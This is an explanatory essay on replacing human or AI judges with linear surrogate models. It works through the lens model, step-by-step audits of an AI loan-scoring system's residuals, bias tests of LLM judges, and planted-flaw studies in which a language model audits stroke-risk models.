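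Karelaia and Hogarth put the average accuracy of surrogates at 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. They calculated the surrogates' accuracy rather than testing it directly, by multiplying G, the match between the surrogate and the outcome model, by Re, the predictability of the outcome. This gives the surrogate's accuracy on the cases used to fit it, and they acknowledge that only new cases can really test a surrogate. Some laboratory tasks also favour the surrogate because their outcomes were generated from a weighted sum, which is the form the surrogate takes. Even so, surrogates were more accurate on average in every group of judges and tasks they examined. The advantage was larger when judges were inexperienced or inconsistent, and smaller when judges had to find the cues for themselves.

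In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out tasks in which judges could learn from feedback. Across the remaining 52 tasks, surrogates gained an average of 0.07, and the gain was positive in 42. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the 95 percent interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. On these data, it is uncertain whether replacing an expert with a surrogate improves accuracy.

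Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies raised the average gain to 0.23 on the 44 tasks with enough information. This estimates the gain under ideal measurement, so an organisation that replaced a judge shouldn't expect a gain that large. The corrected results also show experts gaining more than novices, 0.22 against 0.17. But the uncorrected figures printed beside them are 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, nearly the reverse of the main analysis. The two column headings may be the wrong way round, and the main analysis is the safer guide for this comparison.

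The three reviews share many studies, including Dawes's study of an admissions committee, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would be. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds new evidence from an experiment with preregistered analyses. It asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere. Half of the participants could first look at the temperature curve of an American city of their choice.

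They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for a city and used the curve in place of the forecasts. This reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people who had worked unaided and by 0.63°F for those who had seen an American city's curve. The error fell most for southern cities and did not clearly change for American ones. These surrogates used only the month as a cue, and averaging each person's forecasts for the neighbouring months worked about as well, so the gain evidently came from removing noise.

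It was also small compared with the effect of the other treatment, since seeing an American city's curve reduced the average error from 16.1°F to 12.7°F. Smoothing can't correct a mistaken belief. If someone thinks July is hot in Sydney, a smooth curve through her forecasts will still peak in July.

### When the residual is worth keeping

The lens model equation gives the exact condition for a surrogate to beat its judge. Goldberg subtracted the judge's accuracy from the surrogate's, which is G × Re:

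gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the accuracy that the judge loses by departing from the formula. The second is the accuracy that those departures contribute. Setting the gain to zero and solving for C, the correlation between the two sets of residuals, gives a threshold:

C* = [G × Re / √(1 − Re²)] × √((1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs))

Replacing the judge with its surrogate loses accuracy if C is above C*. With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages of 0.81 for G and 0.79 for Re, the part in square brackets is 1.04. C* is then about 0.35 for a judge with an Rs of 0.80, which is close to the human average, and about 0.17 for a judge with an Rs of 0.95. Human judges' C averaged only 0.05, so it makes sense that surrogates usually beat them.

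The same formula accounts for the difference between experts and novices. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages imply a gain of about 0.13 for novices and 0.02 for experts, close to what Kaufmann and Wittmann found. The gain is smaller for experts because they have a higher C and a slightly higher Rs.

Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's clinicians moved C above the threshold. For the typical psychologist, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08, below the threshold of 0.13, and the surrogate was more accurate. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and treated the average as one judge. Much of the individual noise cancelled out, so Rs rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13, while the threshold fell to 0.09. This composite judge had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for its surrogate, which had little noise left to remove and left out some of the judge's knowledge.

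The choice doesn't have to be between keeping the whole residual and discarding it. An organisation could add only a share k of the residual to the surrogate's prediction, giving s + k × e. When k is 1, this is the judge's own score, and when k is 0, it is the surrogate's. The share that gives the highest accuracy is

k = [C × √(1 − Re²) / √(1 − Rs²)] ÷ [G × Re / Rs]

The next table applies this to four imaginary judges, again with a G of 0.81 and an Re of 0.79.

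| Rs | C | Judge's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Accuracy with half the residual | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 87% |

In the second row, the surrogate beats the judge, but a blend of the two beats both. Whenever C is positive, discarding the whole residual loses useful information, even if the surrogate beats the judge. For the judge in the last row, it is best to leave the scores almost unchanged.

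### Broken legs and averages

Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of knowledge that a formula lacks. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are so rare that no analyst would have included them as a cue. Armstrong, who applies the idea to racehorses, expects surrogates to do badly in such cases but notes that no researcher had found the problem to be serious.

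A surrogate's better overall accuracy than the judge is limited reassurance, because overall accuracy barely reflects rare cues. A cue that is present in one case out of 500 and shifts the outcome by two standard deviations accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in outcomes. A surrogate that ignored this cue could still beat the judge in every comparison in the reviews, but its prediction would be badly wrong for the one applicant in 500 who has it.

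But people may see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that adopted a formula for separating psychosis from neurosis, then stopped using it because it made obvious errors. As far as he and Goldberg knew, no clinician had ever done better than the formula. Dawes also suspects that people remember the times their intuition beat a formula more readily than the times it didn't.

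Business forecasters have found that human judgment can add something to a model. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five business settings. In all five, a combination of the two beat either one alone, and it raised R² by an average of 0.09 over the better one. They proposed weighting the model and the manager equally, and the econometrician Philip Hans Franses later found support for this rule in a large set of sales forecasts. Equal weighting also limits the damage when a manager is wrong, because it halves every departure from the model. These models predicted sales rather than the managers' forecasts, so this wasn't bootstrapping. But the managers could only have improved on the models by contributing something the models lacked.

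In bail decisions, judges did harm on balance when they departed from a model of their own behavior. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied judges in New York City who decide which defendants to release before trial. They trained one model to predict which released defendants would fail to appear in court, and another to predict the judges' decisions. At the same release rate, the model of the judges would have led to fewer failures to appear than the judges' own decisions did, and the model trained on outcomes would have led to even fewer.

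Their model of the judges combined many decision trees. This made it far too complex to read, but it also makes the result more informative, because the model could capture nonlinear relationships and interactions among the recorded facts. What it missed was therefore mostly noise and things absent from the record, such as a defendant's manner in court. The judges' use of such things, together with their inconsistency, evidently made their decisions worse on balance. The size of the effect is less certain, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar caseloads.

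### Judges that hardly vary

Most of the evidence for bootstrapping comes from studies of people, whose judgments are noisy and who are difficult to question repeatedly. A conventional scoring program has no noise to remove. For a language model, averaging its judgments over repeated submissions of the same case reduces the noise without a surrogate, and keeps the systematic residual that a surrogate would discard.

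In the loan example with a C of 0.30, a single score had an accuracy of 0.588. If three-fifths of the residual variance is noise, averaging the scores from ten submissions raises this to 0.605. The surrogate's accuracy, G × Re, is 0.54, so a bank that replaced the AI system with the surrogate, hoping to repeat Goldberg's result, would get less accurate predictions.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a residual is useful, though. If the system departed from the surrogate only because of irrelevant postcodes, C would be zero and the surrogate would beat the system by 0.54 to 0.512, however consistent the system was. Bootstrapping can therefore improve on a perfectly consistent judge, but unless C is negative, the gain can't exceed G × Re × (1 − Rs), which is only 0.028 here.

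Calculating C requires outcomes, but bootstrapping is meant for situations where outcomes are missing. Someone replacing a human judge can rely on fifty years of studies in which C was usually low. AI systems have no comparable record, and their residuals contain a larger share of curves, interactions and unlisted cues than human residuals do. Without repayment records, a bank can't tell from the surrogate's fidelity whether replacing the AI would discard its use of guarantors or its use of postcodes.

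## Auditing the residual step by step

An auditor can find out whether a residual comes from guarantors or from postcodes, even without repayment records. She first measures the noise, then checks whether her formula has the wrong shape, and then looks for cues missing from her list. Finally, she varies each suspected cue in real applications to see whether the score changes. If the bank knows who repaid, she can also check which parts of the residual helped predict repayment.

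Suppose the bank now uses a language model that reads the whole application, including the free-text box. The auditor collects 6,000 applications. She fits her four-cue formula to 2,000 of them, searches for problems in another 2,000, and leaves the last 2,000 untouched until she has specific claims to test. On the second batch, the formula has an R² of 0.80. The model's log-odds scores have a variance of 1.00, so the residual variance is 0.20.

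### Measuring the noise

She submits every application twice, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95. Each score is the sum of a repeatable part and noise, and the noise in one submission is unrelated to the noise in the other. The correlation therefore equals the repeatable share of the variance, which leaves 5 percent for noise. Subtraction gives the rest:

systematic residual = (1 − R²) − (1 − repeat correlation) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

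A variance of 0.15 means the systematic residual is typically about 0.39 in log-odds, which is large enough to change many decisions. For an applicant whose probability is near 50 percent, it shifts the probability by about ten percentage points.

Both figures have to describe single submissions. If the auditor scored her formula against averages of several submissions, most of the noise would already be gone, and subtracting 0.05 would remove it twice.

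Some AI judges are much noisier than this one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions in 50 trials. Reliability, which here means the same as the repeat correlation, was 0.58 for one and 0.77 for the other, so noise made up 42 and 23 percent of the variance. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise equates a reliability of 0.7 with 30 percent measurement error, and treats anything above 0.7 as acceptable. An auditor would need to look more closely before accepting that threshold, because at a reliability of 0.7, a surrogate with an R² of 0.65 would leave only about 5 percent of the variance as systematic residual.

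### What counts as a repeat

A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, some models always give the same answer to the same text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the chosen temperature accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. Temperature hardly changed how harshly each model scored. Repeating the question made the scores more precise but did not remove the bias particular to each model.

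If the bank runs its system at temperature zero, the repeat correlation may be 1, and the auditor would have to call the whole 20 percent systematic. But the scores might change if someone reworded the instructions or listed debts before income. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that rerunning a fixed prompt measures only the randomness of word choice. To measure the effect of phrasing, a researcher has to score the same cases with different paraphrases of the scoring instruction. Three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

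The order of the material can matter as much as the wording. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models had to pick the better of two answers. On one set of questions, six of the eight repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. But all eight showed a bias when the two answers swapped places, and one changed 24 more verdicts per 100 after a swap than after a plain repeat.

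The loan auditor therefore randomly varies the wording of the instructions and the order of the fields between her two submissions, and the scores correlate at 0.95. When she resubmits identical text, the correlation is 0.98. So 2 percent of the variance comes from the model's random choice of words in its output, and 3 percent comes from the wording and order of the prompt. She counts both as noise, since no fact about the applicant could explain either. But she reports them separately because the bank uses one fixed prompt, and if its wording lowers an applicant's score, it will do so every time he applies.

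Asking several different models to judge each case once is no substitute for repeats. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts and split the variance into differences between texts, differences between models, and a remainder. That remainder mixes random noise with each model's own way of reading particular texts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) goes further and separates more sources for judges that choose between two answers:

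log-odds = a × q + b + δ + κ + ε

Here q is how strongly the item favours one answer, a is how strongly this judge responds to such differences, and b is the judge's general leaning. The term δ is the effect of a change in order, prompt or rubric, and κ is this judge's particular reaction to that change. The last term, ε, still includes any lasting quirk in how one judge treats one item, so even with this model an auditor would want each judge to assess the same item more than once.

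### Checking the shape of the formula

Next the auditor checks whether a different formula could predict more of the score from the same four cues. She averages each application's residuals over its submissions and fits a flexible model, such as a large set of decision trees, to predict those averages from the cues. In cross-validation, this model accounts for 5 percent of the variance in scores, mostly because the scores stop rising with income at about $90,000, as they did for Applicant D. When she adds a cap on income and an interaction between debts and missed payments to her formula, the systematic residual falls from 15 percent to 10 percent.

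She also searches for groups of applicants whose residuals are mostly positive or mostly negative, but chance can easily produce such groups. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average over a group of 60 applicants will vary by about 0.06 by chance. If she examines 200 such groups, the most extreme average will typically be about 0.17 from zero even if the formula treats every group correctly.

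A strict way to allow for this is to divide the usual significance threshold by the number of groups, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. A less strict way is to test only the ten most suspicious groups on the last 2,000 applications, which she has not used yet. With ten tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The one group that passes is people with less than a year in their job and debts above 40 percent of income. Their average residual was −0.31 in the search and is −0.20 on the new cases, with a p-value of 0.0005. Some shrinkage is normal, since the search picked the group partly because chance had made its residual more negative.

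Those 60 people account for only about 0.1 percent of the variance in scores, so an auditor who looked only at variance shares would have stopped before finding them. But each of them whose probability is near 50 percent loses about five percentage points.

### Looking for missing cues

The remaining 10 percent depends on something outside the four cues, or on combinations of them too complicated for the flexible model to find. The auditor begins with columns the bank already holds, such as postcodes and application dates. For the free text, she gives a language model pairs of forms that match on the four cues but have very different residuals, and asks what else differs. It proposes forty features, including a guarantor, spelling mistakes and text length. A second model, which isn't given the scores, then codes all forty features on every form.

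The auditor can test each candidate by adding it to the formula as an extra cue and refitting. Regressing the residuals on the candidate instead understates its effect if it correlates with the listed cues. For example, if the four cues predict half the variance in a candidate, the estimate is only half of its effect.

With forty candidates, two would pass an ordinary 5 percent test by luck. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those the analyst reports. Using the Benjamini-Hochberg method, she sorts the forty p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 40. She then accepts that candidate and all those before it. The three that pass are the guarantor, the postcode and the length of the text.

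The same kind of regression can compare an AI judge with people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that both respond to a shared sense of quality and that the model's score also depends on other features:

model's score = β × human score + γ × features

People give only ratings, so the human score is hidden. Maia Polo and colleagues recover the model's score from the probabilities it assigns to each rating, then fit the human ratings to that score and the features together. They test each γ separately and correct for false discoveries. A γ above zero for length means the model gives length more weight than people do, and either might be wrong. The researchers also warn that removing a preference people share would reduce the model's agreement with them.

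### Changing one cue at a time

A candidate feature may predict the residual only because it is correlated with the real cause, so the auditor tests each candidate by editing the forms. She deletes the sentence about a guarantor from 200 forms that have one, and scores fall by 0.95 on average, when noise could move that average by only about 0.03. To test length, she adds a paragraph about how the applicant heard of the bank to 200 other forms, and the scores don't change. Length had predicted the residual because forms that mention a guarantor are longer. When she replaces the suspect postcodes with others, scores rise by 0.85. She also changes the town and street to match, since the model might otherwise react to an inconsistent address.

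| Part of the score | Share of variance | How the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| Four cues in a weighted sum | 80% | Original surrogate |
| Random word choice | 2% | Identical resubmission |
| Wording and order | 3% | Reworded resubmission |
| Income cap and interaction | 5% | Flexible model of the residual |
| Guarantor | 5% | Machine-proposed feature, then deletion |
| Postcode | 3% | Bank records, then replacement |
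| Still unexplained | 2% | Subtraction |

When cues correlate, the shares depend on the order in which she adds them, but the effects from editing forms don't.

Lukassen and colleagues show how to separate the effect of an edit from noise. They compared the eight typed models with seven language models that write out a verdict. For each cue, they counted the verdicts that changed when they added it, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. If 12 in 100 verdicts change with the cue and 2 in 100 change on a repeat, the excess is 10. They counted the excess as a bias only if the lower end of its 95 percent interval was above 5. Without the subtraction, the typical typed model would have looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. With the subtraction, it looked more robust in only three, because the typed models almost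 never change a verdict by chance.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop.

The conclusion can depend on which answer carries the cue. The typed models marked down answers with an invented citation, so a citation on the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66 to 81 percent, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41. Testing the cue only on worse answers would have made the models' judgment look good. A harmless note was also important as a control, because telling a judge that one answer's author belonged to a group such as refugees or women changed about as many verdicts as calling the author a software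 engineer. Any added note had a small effect, and naming a group had no detectable further effect. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a single artificial sentence is a poor test of fairness to real people in those groups.

Most cues flip verdicts that were already close. In most of the tests, a verdict flipped 30 percent of the time if the model had given it a probability below 0.6, and 3 percent of the time if the probability was above 0.9. The probability often moved by more than 0.10 without a flip. The loan auditor should record scores where she can, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show the effect on anyone who isn't near the threshold.

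A missing cue may also lie outside the application. Some systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model along with the new one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with refund and claim requests, each shown with three near-identical past cases. On 65 borderline requests, changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points.

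The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, the model approved the new request 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside stronger cases. The model doesn't seem to be correcting itself, because the effect was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved and those they would have denied. An auditor who swapped the facts and decisions together would see the two effects partly cancel and might conclude that past cases hardly matter.

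The researchers deliberately chose close calls to measure these effects. The effect of the recorded decisions also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. It fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, while the effect of the facts stayed at 22 points.

It also helps to include a version with no cue. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium product, framing some purchases as a treat and others as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was a treat. With neither framing, the models already leaned towards the premium product, and most of the gap came from the routine framing lowering that preference. Without this baseline, the gap would look like the effect of the treat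 framing.

### Testing the parts against repayment

If the bank has repayment records, the auditor can compare each part of the residual with what happened. Suppose the four cues predicted that 82 percent of borrowers with guarantors would repay, and 91 percent did. In the penalised postcodes, the cues predicted 78 percent, and 78 percent repaid. With 300 loans in each group, the margin of error is four to five points. The system's use of guarantors was sensible, but its use of postcodes lowered scores for no reason connected to repayment. The residual correlation C would have combined both effects in one number.

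These figures cover only people who got loans. Someone approved despite a penalised postcode may have had other strengths that the auditor hasn't recorded, so the people the bank turned away might have repaid less often. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, treats this as a central difficulty in judging decisions from outcomes. Their model of New York bail judges suggested that a key problem was that judges treated noise as a signal. An auditor who finds a repeatable residual unrelated to repayment has found a similar problem in an AI system.

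### Judges and mug shots

The most complete example of finding unlisted cues comes from a study of human judges. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examined pretrial jailing decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, in which judges jailed 23.3 percent of defendants. Judges are supposed to base these decisions on the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again.

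Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one model to predict the decisions from the charge, criminal record, age and sex, and a neural network to predict them from the pixels of the mug shot alone. They used 22,696 cases for training and 9,604 for checking results. They locked away another 19,009 until a journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results. Locking cases away protects against a kind of overfitting that ordinary held-back data doesn't prevent, in which researchers try many analyses on the same test cases and keep those that work.

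The two models together had an AUC of 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing, and the face model alone had 0.625. The face model alone therefore achieved 45 percent of the combined improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). Measured by R², the share was 27 percent (0.03 of 0.11). Defendants in the top quarter of the face model's predictions were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter, while the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

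These are shares of the predictable variation, which was only a small part of the total variation in decisions (R² of 0.11). We can't tell how much of the rest is noise, because the same judge can't decide the same defendant's case twice. The shares also don't measure what the face adds to the court record. A mug shot reveals a defendant's sex, which the other model already had as an input, and sex was by far the strongest known influence on the face model's predictions.

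To test whether the network's predictions only reflected what psychologists already knew about faces, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything viewers could sense but not name. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time. The ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for all of these barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions.

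To find out what else the network had detected, they first considered maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions most. Such a map highlights nearly the whole face and doesn't show what would have to change to alter the prediction. So they trained a second system to generate realistic mug shots and altered each synthetic face step by step until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. This produced pairs of similar faces with very different predictions, in one case 13 percent and 41 percent.

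Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested the method on age, which everyone can recognise. People who saw pairs of faces that differed in predicted age picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people saw pairs that differed in predicted detention. Their accuracy started close to chance but reached 67 percent after 30 pairs with feedback. Nearly 40 percent of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed they looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the differences because researchers might see whatever they hoped to see.

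Other people then rated the real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. To look for a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan matched jailed defendants with released ones who were equally well-groomed, trained a new network on the matched cases, and generated new pairs. This time about 22 percent of the comments referred to a heavier or fuller face. Defendants one standard deviation higher on grooming were jailed 2.0 percentage points less often, and those one standard deviation higher on heaviness were jailed 2.8 points less often.

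The evidence is stronger for a heavy face than for grooming. Once the analysis controls for the known features and for heaviness, the effect of grooming halves and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The known features and the two new ones together explain only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.

A correlation between grooming and judges' decisions doesn't prove that judges react to grooming, so Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which people played the judge. They varied how well-groomed or heavy synthetic faces looked and assigned criminal records to the faces at random. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. This is good evidence that appearance can sway such decisions, though the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

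Finally, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether judges might be using faces as a sign of real risk. From how judges responded to predicted risk, they calculated that a one-unit increase in the face model's prediction would have to correspond to a 1.14-unit increase in rearrest to justify the judges' behaviour. Among released defendants, the increase was 0.61. To make up the difference, the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants, whose behaviour nobody could observe. Police, who decide whom to rearrest, may also respond to faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude only tentatively that the judges were making errors, and that caution seems appropriate.

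### Finding and hiding discrimination

Auditors often use regressions to test whether a system treats two groups differently after adjusting for legitimate differences between them. Their choice of what to adjust for can produce a false disparity or hide a real one. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe both errors in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

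Suppose the loan system adds 1.0 to the score of anyone with a guarantor and ignores group membership. If 10 percent of group one and 30 percent of group two have guarantors, group one will score 0.20 lower on average. Because of omitted-variable bias, an auditor who compares people with the same four cues but has no record of guarantors will report a disparity of 0.20, although the system treats equally risky applicants alike.

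Suppose instead that the system takes 0.85 off the score in certain postcodes that have no bearing on repayment, and that 60 percent of group one live there but only 10 percent of group two. On average, the penalty lowers group one's scores by 0.43 more than group two's. If the auditor controls for postcode in her regression, she will be comparing people who live in the same postcode, and the measured disparity will drop to zero. This is included-variable bias, and an auditor who controls for everything to avoid the first error will make this one.

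Jung and colleagues propose a method for decisions with a clearly measurable aim, such as lending to people who will repay. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each applicant's risk, then compares the groups while controlling for that estimate alone. The false disparity disappears because guarantors affect repayment and therefore the estimate, while the real disparity remains visible because these postcodes affect neither. Finally, the analyst calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and showed that the usual tests can mislead.

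The method can't correct for discrimination in the repayment records. If some groups defaulted more because the bank charged them higher interest, the comparison will make their lower scores look justified.

### Faults the surrogate copies

None of these tests can find a fault that the surrogate reproduces. Suppose a missed payment justifies lowering the log-odds by 0.20, but the system lowers them by 0.60 every time. The surrogate will have a weight of −0.60 and the residual will be zero, so the tests will find nothing even though everyone with a missed payment gets too low a score. The same happens if the system scores all applicants half a point too low, because the surrogate's constant will be half a point too low as well.

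The audit can even hide a fault from someone who reads only the final R², because the surrogate matches the system almost perfectly once the auditor has added the postcode to her formula.

The formula therefore needs its own review. With repayment records, the auditor can compare its weights with those of an outcome model, which would expose the excessive penalty for missed payments. Without them, she can review the weights with someone who knows lending and the law, asking whether each cue should count, in which direction, and roughly how much. She should also ask what each cue might be a proxy for, since a weight on years in the current job could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. The easiest way to measure how often auditors find a fault by either method is to plant one deliberately.

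## Tests with planted flaws

The loan audit left 2 percent of the variance in the scores unexplained. The auditor can't tell whether this is harmless or includes another penalty like the one on postcodes, because nobody has a list of a real system's faults to compare with her report. To find out how often her method misses faults, she needs a system whose faults are known. A colleague could make one by copying the loan system and, without telling her, adding a fault, such as subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of everyone who applied on a Friday. He should also give her unaltered copies to check how often she reports an added fault where there is none, because she could avoid missing any by reporting one in every copy.

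*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier form of this design on image classifiers. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds and could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time with no animal in the picture. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced its answers highlighted the background. But when 54 people saw the maps and rated whether the model was ready to sell, some still recommended it. When the planted flaw was of another kind, such as mislabelled training pictures, people made little use of the maps and rejected the model mainly because its answers were wrong. A method can therefore display a flaw without the user acting on it, so a test should score what the auditor reports.

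### Thirty-two stroke models

Liu and Yang compared surrogates of stroke models with an analyst's surrogates, after planting flaws in most of the models. Their data came from a large trial that recorded 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They used the 11,749 patients who entered by March 1995 to train four kinds of model: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models. All eight had an AUC of about 0.79 on later patients, so the neural networks had no advantage over the regressions.

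Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model f by adding a term δ to its log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

| Planted flaw | What δ does | What counted as finding it | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | Subtracts 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Reporting a group that largely overlaps with the real one, with a shift of −0.5 or lower | 24 of 24 |
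| Reversed effect | Turns the effect of a known risk factor into its negative | Naming the factor | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1.0 above a certain age, blood pressure or delay | Naming the input, the direction and roughly the right cut-off | 24 of 24 |

To reverse an effect, the researchers compared a patient's score with the score the same patient would get without the risk factor, and subtracted twice the difference, because subtracting it once would only have removed the effect. A shift of −1.0 turns a predicted risk of 50 percent into 27 percent.

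The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and request predictions for any patients it made up, but it couldn't see inside the models or read any real patient's record. Its instructions were to write a surrogate, list problems of the three kinds in the table, and list relationships a doctor would not expect, with no mention of planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run and used a program to apply them. They logged every calculation and found no attempt to look inside the tool in these 96 runs.

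GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate is 80 to 99 percent.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. It tested possible subgroups much as the loan auditor tested her candidate features. But Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. They also revised the script before the audits, because an early version had found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes. GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge.

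All three of its misses were on the same flaw, in a logistic regression that predicted death. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, raised the log-odds by 0.29 in the clean model and lowered them by 0.29 in the flawed copy, a change of 0.58. This was the smallest of the reversals, but its size may not fully explain the misses. Reversing the effect of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a neural network moved the affected patients' scores only slightly more, by 0.63 on average, and all three runs found it. One missed flaw is not enough evidence to determine whether size was the only reason.

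An audit of residuals would miss this flaw, just as it would miss the loan system's excessive penalty for missed payments, because a surrogate fitted to the flawed copy reproduces the flaw by giving visuospatial disorder a weight of −0.29.

### Fidelity and length

The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, while the analyst used the same 42 terms for every model. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates fit better, with a mean R² of 0.976 compared with 0.959. The extra length may not account for all of that gain, because GPT-6 Astra could also tailor its terms to each model. Both sets of surrogates fit the neural networks least well, with a mean R² of 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra's and 0.925 for the analyst's.

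Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in 128 terms at a glance, though a computer can test them. A surrogate this hard to read loses much of its appeal to auditors.

A long surrogate can also move a flaw out of the residual. One planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. A plain weighted sum can't express that combination, so part of the flaw stays in the residual. A surrogate that includes the product of the two inputs can reproduce the flaw exactly, and it then appears as one of 128 lines in the surrogate. An auditor who wants both fidelity and readability may do better with two surrogates, a short one to read and a long one to show what the short one leaves out.

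### Why overall fidelity is a poor alarm

It would be convenient if a flaw caused a noticeable drop in R². Suppose a surrogate reproduces the clean model perfectly, and an auditor applies it to a copy that shifts the scores of a share p of patients by an amount d. Once she has adjusted the surrogate's constant, the residuals consist of nothing but the flaw, and their variance is

p × (1 − p) × d²

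Each planted subgroup contained between 6 and 13 percent of patients, and d was 1.0. The table compares the smallest and largest subgroups with two of the reversals.

| Flaw | Patients affected | Average shift | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subgroup | 6% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Largest subgroup | 13% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Unconsciousness reversed | 1% | 3.85 | 0.15 |
| Visuospatial disorder reversed (missed) | 18% | 0.58 | 0.05 |

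Liu and Yang don't report the total variance of the models' log-odds, but a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.79 would have a variance of roughly 1.6. With that variance, a surrogate that completely missed a subgroup flaw would still have an R² between 0.93 and 0.97.

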